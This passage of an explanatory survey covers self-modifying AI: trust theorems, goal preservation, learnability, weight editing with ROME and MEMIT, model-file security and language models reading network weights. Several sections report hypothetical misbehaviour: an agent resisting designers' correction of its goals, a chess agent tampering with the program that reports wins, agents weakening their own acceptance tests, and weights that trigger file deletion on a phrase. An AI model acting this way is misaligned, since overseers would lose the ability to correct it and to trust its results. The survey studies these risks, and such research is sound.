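Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, tried to turn this reply into guarantees about self-modification. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan for every situation in one calculation. If only outward behaviour affects the results, then any plan that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. But this case involves hardly any trust, because the agent settles everything in that one calculation.

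In a more realistic version, the agent makes each choice separately and knows only the rule that will govern its later choices. Demski and colleagues again prove that it has no reason to modify itself, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. Each modification can change the response to only one observation and can't set off further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later action as accurately as if it knew which action that was, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

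They call these results sketches. The theorems guarantee stability rather than improvement, because an agent that meets all the assumptions never gains anything by changing itself. So the probabilistic reply avoids the proof that self-trust is impossible, but doesn't yet give a guarantee that anyone could apply to a real system.

Another approach keeps logical reasoning but weakens it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents that don't always know whether they know something, so Löb's theorem no longer follows.

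### Whether an agent would change its own goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a future version with different goals would be less likely to achieve the current ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) found that whether an agent does this depends on how it evaluates the future.

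In their model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the agent's next utility function or its next policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so the value of a future is

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …,

where each u is the utility at one step, between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of computing this value:

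- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function, and assumes that its current policy will go on choosing the actions.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts the actions that its modified self would take.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a command in place of a move. Suppose a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, γ is 0.9, and the agent normally wins 60% of its games. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and normal play is worth 6. After the change, the agent has no reason to play well and wins only 10% of its games.

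| Agent | Value of leaving its goal alone | Value it assigns to the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, so may make it by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy the realistic agent later adopts will choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that saves computing time. The researchers admit that its good performance is "nearly tautological", since it maximises the quantity that defines good performance. More usefully, they found that the two other methods, which a designer could easily adopt without noticing, both allow arbitrarily bad results.

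Goal preservation isn't always desirable. If the designers got the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may also remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so the chess player might leave its goal alone and tamper with the program that reports who won.

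The proof assumes that the agent knows how each change will affect its later behaviour and always picks the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed the second assumption. They considered an agent whose choices can fall short of the best available value by up to ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, its worst-case loss is

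ε / γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows about tenfold every 22 steps. By step 67 it has reached 10, the most the agent could have gained. Because of discounting, a change that will do serious damage 66 steps from now reduces the value the agent calculates today by less than 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size may accept it.

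Mistaken beliefs about the environment are less dangerous in this model. With the same γ and an error of 0.01 in its beliefs, an agent that always chooses the action it believes is best can lose at most about 1.65, and this limit doesn't grow with time. The agent keeps its nearly correct beliefs because it expects that changing them would make things worse.

However, Tětek and colleagues still assume that the agent has perfect control over its modifications. When a language model weakens one direction in a weight matrix, the edit can have side effects that the model didn't predict. The change that looks best could turn out much worse than doing nothing, which is closer to the case where losses grow than to the case where they stay bounded. The error might also be far larger than any small ε. Neither theorem gives a reason to expect that such a system's goals will survive its own edits.

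### When a modified system can still learn

Even a system that keeps its goals could damage its ability to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when self-modification preserves a standard guarantee called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A set of possible rules is PAC learnable if a learner given enough random examples will very probably pick a rule almost as good as the best in the set, whatever the source of the examples.

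The number of examples needed depends on the capacity of the set of rules. Capacity is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which the set contains a rule to fit every possible labelling. Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that labels points on a line as plus or minus according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so these rules can fit every labelling of d + 1 points but not every labelling of d + 2, which makes their VC dimension d + 1.

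Suppose the learner has 20 examples and can raise the degree whenever that improves the fit. At degree 19 it can fit all 20 perfectly, even if someone chose the labels by flipping a coin. Each increase in degree improved the fit, but after enough of them, a perfect fit is no evidence about the 21st point.

According to the theorem, self-modification preserves PAC learnability if and only if the set of all rules the agent could reach, through any series of changes it would accept, has a finite VC dimension. Low capacity at each moment isn't enough. An agent that holds only one rule at a time always has a VC dimension of zero, but if it can move to any rule at all, it can fit any data.

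A model that only edits its existing weights meets the condition automatically, because the number of possible settings is finite. With 27 billion weights of 16 bits each, the VC dimension can't exceed 432 billion. But a guarantee based on that figure would need hundreds of billions of examples, so it is useless for an edit tested on 500 problems. Trained networks often do well on new data with far fewer examples than such bounds require, for reasons this theory doesn't cover. The condition matters more for an agent's software, since memories, tools and code can keep growing. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that keeps adding components to pass a visible set of tests, much as the polynomial learner keeps raising the degree.

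One proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it passes two tests. The change must reduce the error on separate validation data by more than a set margin, and the new set of rules must stay within a limit fixed before anyone looks at those data. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ. This also limits the number of changes the system can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the system can accept at most ten changes.

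The guarantee requires training and validation examples drawn independently from one unchanging source, which an agent in use rarely has. It also requires that the agent can't weaken the gates. If the agent can edit them, a further gate has to protect them, and so on. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully solve this regress. In practice, someone has to keep the acceptance test outside the system's reach.

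*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to human control. Developers correct a model with a limited number of examples, such as ratings of its answers. If the model's capacity can grow without limit, it may fit those corrections without applying them to new situations.

### Tests in place of proofs

Developers of current self-modifying systems use tests to evaluate changes. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent described in a later section, is named after Schmidhuber's design but tests its rewrites on programming tasks instead of proving them useful.

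The mathematics of such a test is simple if the problems are a random sample of the tasks that matter and nobody used them to write the changes. Suppose that k candidates each attempt n problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured success rate is within

√(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For one candidate, 500 problems and δ = 0.05, this is 6.1 percentage points. For eight candidates it is 7.6. A developer can get a guarantee of this kind without understanding the change at all, which is why tests work for weight edits that no one can analyse.

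In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own harness. In one experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they selected the best rewrite on 48 programming problems and scored it on 100 others. Over twelve runs, the selected rewrites had an average success rate of 87.0%, compared with 81.2% for the original harness. Their method beat a simpler way of choosing rewrites by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 5.0). It also beat a more established method by 1.9 points, but that interval ran from −0.9 to 4.7, so the two may be equally good.

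A Gödel machine would need a proof about its entire future, but a test supports conclusions only about the kind of task it samples and the behaviour it scores. For example, a rewrite that helps an agent solve more programming problems could also make it more likely to delete a user's files, and its success rate on those problems wouldn't show this.

Rare failures are especially hard to find. If a system passes 500 random tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. A fault that appears in one task out of 10,000 has a 95% chance of escaping those tests, yet it would appear about 100 times in a million tasks. A fault triggered only by a particular phrase might never appear in a random sample.

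Task performance is also weak evidence of how good a system is at making its next version. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability directly. The researchers let agents improve their own procedure for making improvements while working on paper review and robotics, then used that procedure to build agents for grading mathematics, where it remained effective. But the underlying language models, the tasks and the method of evaluation stayed fixed, and the researchers say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

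## How weights, training data and software differ in practice

The same test can score a change to a line of Python, a weight or a training document. But the three differ greatly in how easy it is to make a change, predict its effects and undo it.

| | Software | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it? | Yes, with effort for large programs | Only the names and sizes of the matrices | Yes, but there is far too much to read in full |
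| Can one part change alone? | Usually | One number can, but many functions share it | One document can, but its effect mixes with the others' |
| How soon does a change act? | The next time the program runs | Once the new weights are loaded | Only after training |
| What does it cost? | Mostly the work of writing and testing | About 0.1 to 6 seconds of computing per fact, depending on the method | Minutes for a small fine-tuning run, up to a whole new training run |
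| How predictable is the result? | Good for local changes, worse for interactions | The intended answer usually appears; side effects are only partly predictable | Poor for a single document |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, often one change at a time | Yes, from a saved copy; removing one old edit is harder | Deleting a document leaves the trained weights as they were |

### Software

Suppose an agent's harness contains the line `max_attempts = 3`, which limits how many times the agent retries a failed command. A programmer can search for the variable's name, change the 3 to a 5 and run the tests. A version-control system such as Git records the change and can reverse it months later while keeping most of the work done since.

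Interactions between parts of a large program can also be hard to notice. Suppose a change raises the number of attempts from three to five, and each takes up to 30 seconds. The maximum total time rises from 90 seconds to 150. Another part of the system might stop any command after two minutes, so the command could now be cut off before it finishes, even though tests of each part alone would pass.

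A harness also contains prompts, which are as easy to read and edit as any text. But the weights determine how the model responds to a prompt, so the effect of a small change in wording is harder to predict than the effect of changing a line of Python.

### Why weights are hard to read

A weight file has named parts too, such as `layers.12.mlp.down_proj.weight` for a matrix in one feed-forward block. *BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses such names to apply some software engineering practices to weights. The user writes a short plan of operations, adds checks on the size and values of each matrix, and gets a log of what the tool did. In one trial, the researchers applied a series of changes and then reversed them. The restored model chose the same next token as the original on all 50 test prompts.

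These checks confirm that the tool carried out the plan, but not that the plan was good. A matrix's name gives its position in the network, but not which facts or skills depend on it. Barmina and colleagues note that changing the wrong matrices can make a model worse without causing an error message.

Individual numbers don't have fixed roles either. For example, a network might have one input, x, and two hidden ReLU units. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and turns a negative result into 0. The network then multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds the results.

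| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| Network B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network B is network A with its two units swapped. The networks compute the same function even though every weight is different, but averaging their weights produces a network that no longer computes it.

Real networks have the same symmetry on a much larger scale. Each feed-forward block of Qwen3.8-27B has 17,408 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 66,000 digits. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes reordering and other changes that leave a network's behaviour the same, such as adding one constant to all the output scores before the network turns them into probabilities. It also covers methods for matching the units of two separately trained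 networks before merging the networks. A number-by-number comparison of two weight files is therefore useful mainly when one file is an edited copy of the other.

### How ROME and MEMIT edit a fact

Researchers can nevertheless change single facts stored in a model's weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which can make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

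They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves such facts. They ran the model normally on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name. They then repeated the noisy run, each time restoring one hidden state from the normal run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers contributed most at that token.

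ROME treats one matrix in such a block as a lookup table, in which an input (the key) retrieves an output (the value). It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the matrix's inputs at the last token. This is the key.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output that would make the model answer "Paris" while still treating the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. This is the value. The weights stay fixed during the search.
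3. Calculate a rank-one change that makes the matrix return the new value for that key, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible.

A small example shows why some disturbance remains. Suppose the matrix is a single row, (2, 5), and the key is (1, 0), so the output is 2 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 2. Adding 5 times the key to the row changes it to (7, 5) and raises the output to 7. The output for the unrelated key (0, 1) is still 5, but the output for (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the edited key, rises from 5.2 to 8.2. ROME reduces this problem by collecting keys from Wikipedia text and shifting the change towards directions that are rare among them.

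In a test of 10,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, 99.8% of ROME's edits produced the new answer. But ROME edits only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still omit it from a list of Paris landmarks.

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, calculates one change for thousands of facts together and spreads it over several layers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to put 10,000 facts into layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The edited model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the question was rephrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

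### Thousands of edits in a row

A system that keeps modifying itself can't make all its changes in one batch, because it doesn't know the later ones yet. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, the model steadily lost other facts, although it forgot earlier edits only about a third as often as it did with ROME.

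Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, one at a time, in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect stored knowledge from edits, failed after about 2,000. The model stopped giving the new answers and also got much worse at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Making 10,000 edits in a single batch did not cause this damage.

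Their explanation concerns how large the weights can become. If a method calculates each edit without regard to the earlier ones, the worst-case size grows in proportion to the number of edits. If it protects the earlier edits, the size grows with the logarithm of that number. Liu and colleagues derived an update that avoids this growth. After each new fact, it gives the same matrix as one batch edit containing all the facts so far, and the size stays below a fixed limit. (The match is exact only for one layer, or for layers with independent targets.)

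With this method, Qwen3-8B held up much better on made-up facts:

| | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Gives it when the question is rephrased | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Keeps its original answer to unrelated prompts | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The third row is a reason for caution because the model rarely gave its original answers to the unrelated prompts in this test, even though it kept its general abilities. The rate was already low after 1,000 edits, so later edits caused little of the damage.

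A weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input far more than others. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the most amplified directions, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting those directions helped models keep working through up to 20,000 edits.

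Some recent methods go much further. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 20,000 factual questions, in batches of 100. Mistral-7B answered 44.5% correctly before editing. It answered 0% correctly after editing with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, and 87.4% with the paper's own method, StableEdit. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit reached 86.1% on the same questions but only 4.5% on another set, so a method's results on one model or data set are a poor guide to its results on another.

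StableEdit rescales each edit using running averages from all the earlier ones. As the averages become more accurate, later edits interfere less with each other, and early edits can help later ones succeed. After 500,000 edits, Llama-3-8B still gave 72.4% of the new answers, and its accuracy on unrelated questions had risen from 38.9% to 53.8%.

So repeated edits don't have to ruin a model. But these experiments insert short factual answers, and a system trying to improve itself would more often need to change a skill, such as how it plans or checks its work. A skill has no single correct output that an edit could insert.

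### Side effects of a successful edit

An edit can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited a model to give English instead of French as the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux. When they then prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", it again answered "English".

The researchers tested nine editing methods on four data sets. In one set, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts after MEMIT edits, but also to 69.4% of prompts containing "not". In another set, it made this error on only 6.2% of prompts containing "not", so the error rate depends on the kind of fact. An edited Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of ordinary prompts, but when asked whether the same facts were true or false, it judged only 37.3% of them to be true. The edits seem to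 have linked a name to a word more than they changed what the model treats as true.

Editing one fact in a model can also change its answers about other facts, including ones with no obvious connection. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) give the example of an edit about politics that changes an answer about music. They tried to predict such effects by comparing the model's hidden states for two facts before any edit. The more similar the hidden states were, the more an edit to one fact tended to change the model's output for the other. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and the size of the change was about 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

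This method is a useful warning system, but it ranks only the facts that someone thought to include. Baser and colleagues also chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of effects, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

One way to avoid these side effects is to store changeable facts outside the main weights. *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (Kim, 2026) describes a model that stores each new fact as a separate record, which a person can read or delete. A record takes effect only if its subject appears word for word in the last 64 tokens and the hidden state closely matches a stored one. After 10,000 additions, a small model answered 99.9% of the edited questions correctly and kept 98.2% of its answers to unrelated ones. The method works this well because the records are closer to a database than to weights. The strict matching also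 means that a fact has no effect when a question only hints at its subject.

An edit to the weights is easy to undo if someone has kept the old file, but restoring that file also removes every later change. Suppose a system adds edit A to a matrix and then edit B. Subtracting A leaves the original matrix plus B, but B may not work properly if the system calculated it from the model's behaviour with A in place. Software has similar dependencies, but a programmer can often find them by reading the code.

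### Training data

Training data is the easiest of the three to read in small pieces, but its effect on the model's behavior is the hardest to trace. Anyone can open a document and correct a date, and the model will keep giving the old date until someone retrains it.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 27 billion weights on a million tokens therefore takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or seven minutes on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Training the model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take the same chip about 128 years, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once. Ma and colleagues describe full retraining as usually too expensive for updating facts, and this is the main reason for editing weights directly.

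Fine-tuning on just the new facts takes little compute, but it can overwrite what the model learned earlier. In Kim's experiment, the model recalled at most 36.3% of the 10,000 facts after full fine-tuning or LoRA. Both methods also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, above 1,000, compared with about 46 for the undamaged model on a similar test. Developers can reduce this damage by mixing in older data, but then each update needs more training.

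The effect of a single document is hard to predict because it depends on everything else in the training run. A 1,000-token document is one part in ten billion of a 10-trillion-token data set, but one part in a thousand of a million-token fine-tuning set. The document's position matters too. In the case described earlier, two training examples flipped a stored bit in one order and erased it in the other. Data can also give a model traits that no reader would notice in the data, as a later section describes.

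A researcher could measure a document's effect by comparing models trained with it and without it. A reliable answer would take several runs of each kind, because changing the random seed also changes the result.

Deleting a document from the training data after a model has trained on it doesn't remove its influence from the weights. To remove that influence, the developer has to go back to a copy of the model saved before that training, or train again without the document.

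### Weights as a compiled program

In 2017, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, compared neural networks to ordinary software in his essay *Software 2.0*. In his comparison, the data set and the design of the network are the source code. Training compiles them into the trained network, which is like a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs.

This fits the usual division of labour, in which developers work mainly on the data and the training recipe, and users receive the result. Weights, like a binary, run efficiently and are very hard to read. In the essay, Karpathy also gave a practical reason for leaving them to training, which is that coding directly in weights is "kind of hard (I tried)" (quoted in Boykis, 2017, *Data ex machina*).

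But a compiler normally produces a program with the same behaviour every time it compiles the same source. Training with a different random seed can produce networks A and B from the earlier table, which differ in every weight but compute the same function. It can also produce networks that fit the training data equally well but disagree about new inputs. Someone with all the data and training code may still be unable to reproduce a particular model without the seed and the exact order of calculations.

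When an ordinary program crashes, a debugger can often point to the line of source code responsible, because the compiler can record which instructions came from which line. Model weights have no equivalent tool. Each training example can change billions of weights slightly, and later examples change the same weights again, so no weight comes from a single document.

Changing a network's weights directly has become routine, whereas programmers sometimes patch a binary but usually prefer to change the source and compile again. Developers merge models, add low-rank edits and insert facts, and language models have begun to write weights themselves, as the next two sections describe. After a ROME edit, there may be no data set that would produce exactly those weights. In that case, the weights are the only complete record of the program, so anyone who retrains from the original data will lose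 the edit.

### File formats and code that runs on loading

Weight files can contain code as well as data. Pickle, a general format for saving Python objects, was for years the standard way to store PyTorch models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calling a Python function. The instructions run when the file is loaded, before the network processes any tokens. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, warns in its guide *Pickle Scanning* that attackers can use this to run any code they like on the computer that loads the file.

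Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a safetensors file contains a short text header followed by raw numbers, with nothing for the computer to execute. The loader reads the header to find each matrix and copies the numbers into memory. An outside security audit, reported in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, found no serious flaw that would let a file run code. Older formats remain in use, however, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still described pickle as a widespread security problem.

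Either kind of file can hold the same matrices, and the network computes the same thing. The files differ in the interpreter that reads them first. Safetensors protects a computer from the file but not from the model's behavior. Weights that make a model write insecure code, or make an agent delete files when it sees a certain phrase, do so just as reliably when loaded from a safetensors file.

In 2025, people argued about whether Debian, a free operating system, should treat weights as software. In a discussion on the news site LWN, an editor who posts as jzb argued in *Back to basics* (2025) that weights differ from audio files or PDFs because people use them to perform a task. A speech-recognition model, for instance, could learn to leave out certain words. jzb added that some fonts might fall in between, and a reader replied with a link to a font that is also a language model.

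### Whether publishing weights is speech

American law raises a similar question, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected his source code because programmers use code to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion and the government settled, but other courts have followed its reasoning.

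Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that First Amendment protection for code shouldn't generally extend to weights. He accepts that code is sometimes speech, but only when its role in communication outweighs its function. He reasons that people can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at a model's billions of weights, which are mainly used to make a machine do something. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who publishes weights as a protest against regulation.

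The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla took the opposing side in a comment to the US government. They cited the rulings on source code and warned that courts might find export controls on weights unconstitutional because the controls would hinder scientific discussion. The lower court in Bernstein's case had gone further and treated even compiled code as a protected language. Researchers exchange weights to study them, much as they exchange data. Rozenshtein replies that even if the law protects scientific data, people use weights mainly to run models, not to describe the world.

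His description of how weights work is sound, but it doesn't settle the legal question. Source code also instructs a machine, and the court protected it anyway, so the argument depends on whether people can read the weights. That may change as researchers develop better tools for extracting information from them. Even then, a court would have to decide whether information that only a computer can extract counts as communication between people.

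## Language models that read and write the weights of other networks

A person learns almost nothing from reading a network's raw weights, but language models have begun to do better. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post of 2 November, four researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks do from their weights, repair a failing network, and write working networks from scratch, without gradient descent. They called this weight-space programming. They predicted that reasoning by language models would soon replace the simple update rules that developers now use to optimise weights.

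The MIT team released the full logs of every experiment, so other researchers could check the work within days. The main results held up, but people disagree about what they mean.

### What Astra could see and run

In some of the experiments, Astra received the weights as text and had to answer in one reply, with no tools. In others it wrote Python code to analyse the weights, and sometimes it could also run the network to see how it behaved. Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that the summary of the work does not clearly distinguish these set-ups. The table follows his breakdown.

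| Astra's task | Weights in the network | Used Python? | Ran the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a failing car controller | 172,000 | No | No, but saw one recorded failure | Success rate from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks for three small video games | About 20,000 | No | No | Beat the longest-trained baseline in one game, lost in two |
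| Name the language of a small text model | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 right |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Yes | Up to 50 passes | Beat trained networks |
| Pick out a sycophantic language model | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, with some internal signals visible | 270 million | Yes | Up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 right |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Yes | Up to 50 passes | 7.9% to 48.1% |
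| Improve Gemma 3 at mathematics | 270 million | Yes | Up to 50 passes | Almost no change |

The networks on which Astra worked from raw numbers alone had at most 172,000 weights, and every experiment on a language model used Python. In the Qwen and Gemma repairs, each "pass" covered a whole batch of problems or texts, so 50 passes provided a lot of feedback.

The car controller is the most impressive of the experiments without tools. The car had to back up before jumping a ramp, and the trained network never managed this in 256 attempts. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Maier (2026) accepts the measurement in *Weight-Space Programming* but points out that it covers one task and one edit.

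### Reading what a network does

For the game-naming test, Takehi and colleagues trained networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Freeway and Pac-Man. They used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each game takes place on a 10 by 10 grid. The network's inputs have five channels, which mark the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. The prompt labelled each channel. From the numbers and these labels, Astra identified the Breakout network with 99% confidence.

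The labels help a great deal because they tie 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights to a known cell and a known kind of object. The five channels over 100 cells make 500 inputs, and each input connects to 32 units in the first layer. Training leaves a visible pattern in these weights, because an input that is never active gets no gradient and keeps its small starting weights. In Breakout, the paddle moves only along the bottom row, so the large weights in the "agent" channel lie along that row.

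In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) turned these weights into heatmaps with a few lines of Python. He argues that a person who saw the heatmaps without labels could immediately name at least three of the four games. Few people could do the arithmetic for thousands of weights in their heads, but recognising the result takes no special insight into networks.

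Astra identified the game from the weights rather than by guessing. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the British institute for AI and data science, repeated the test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix.

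Smaller models can also do some of this. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got correct answers from an open model running on a laptop. The Turing researchers tested the same model 132 times and found it was right only 38% of the time, compared with 15% on shuffled weights.

They then trained networks on three games that weren't in the MIT experiments: Whac-A-Mole, a game in which a falling asteroid tries to hit a spaceship that shoots back, and a shooter whose agent stays on the middle row and fires up or down. Astra worked out the layout of all three. One early Whac-A-Mole network had learned to use only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

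Astra mostly failed to infer the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, the agent hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action, but Astra inferred that the agent collected moles by stepping on them. It never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets. It did better in one of three attempts at the shooter. There it inferred that "up" and "down" must fire shots, because both actions had strong weights although the agent never left its row.

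In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small pictures of vehicles and animals. Claude identified the data set and recognized that the output weights split the ten classes into two groups. Ahmed then renumbered the classes. Claude still found the right groups, but it assumed the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it misidentified every pair of classes it tried to explain.

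In another test, Claude mistook a satellite-image classifier, which was 99.57% accurate, for a network trained on animal photographs. It labelled one output "frog" because of a feature that responds most to trees. These tests were mostly single attempts with one model, but they show why a correct guess about a well-known data set is weak evidence that a model has understood the weights.

Language models are much harder to read than game networks. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, was sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with whatever users say. Astra failed in all four attempts, even though it could analyse the weights with Python. After the researchers let it see the models' attention patterns (which tokens draw information from which) on texts it chose, it got all three pairs right. Random guessing would achieve this one time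 in eight. Astra had some success at picking out deliberately poisoned models, as a later section describes.

Astra did find some of the working parts of three small text models with 7.2 million weights each. Certain attention heads in such models copy earlier text, and Astra's list of these heads matched direct measurements exactly in all three. It found them by multiplying weight matrices together, a method that human researchers had published but that was not in the prompt.

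### Writing a network in one reply

In the writing experiment, Astra received the description and source code of a game from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. It had to return every weight of a network that plays the game, in one reply and without running code. Its Breakout network, with 20,486 weights, averaged 517 points over 1,000 games. The MIT team's network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO.

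The Breakout margin is probably due in large part to a weak baseline. The Turing researchers cite a tuned version of PPO that reached about 679 points, though the scores may not be directly comparable. In the other two games, Astra's networks scored lower than the trained ones: 53.2 against 55.2 in Asterix, and 53.1 against 88.9 in Seaquest.

When the Turing researchers repeated the Breakout experiment three times, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check whether Astra had memorised a Breakout network, they asked it for networks to play two versions of the game that don't exist anywhere else, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The new networks averaged 515 points on each version. The network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these versions, so Astra must have worked from the code it was given.

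Two units in Astra's network track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The next layer moves the paddle towards that column, and the network ignores the bricks.

The Turing researchers could establish this with unusual certainty because the network can be translated back into code. They gave its weights to Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra separately and asked each for an equivalent Python program. They let both models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Each program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

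A network that learned the game from experience with PPO uses nearly all its weights, with a median size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. In Astra's sparse network, the few weights in use have a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000.

Language models have only recently become able to write such networks. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a Python program that scored 580 in Breakout, but the network it wrote for the same game scored about 31 because it couldn't express the strategy in weights. Astra, released that September, writes networks that score half to two-thirds as much as its programs.

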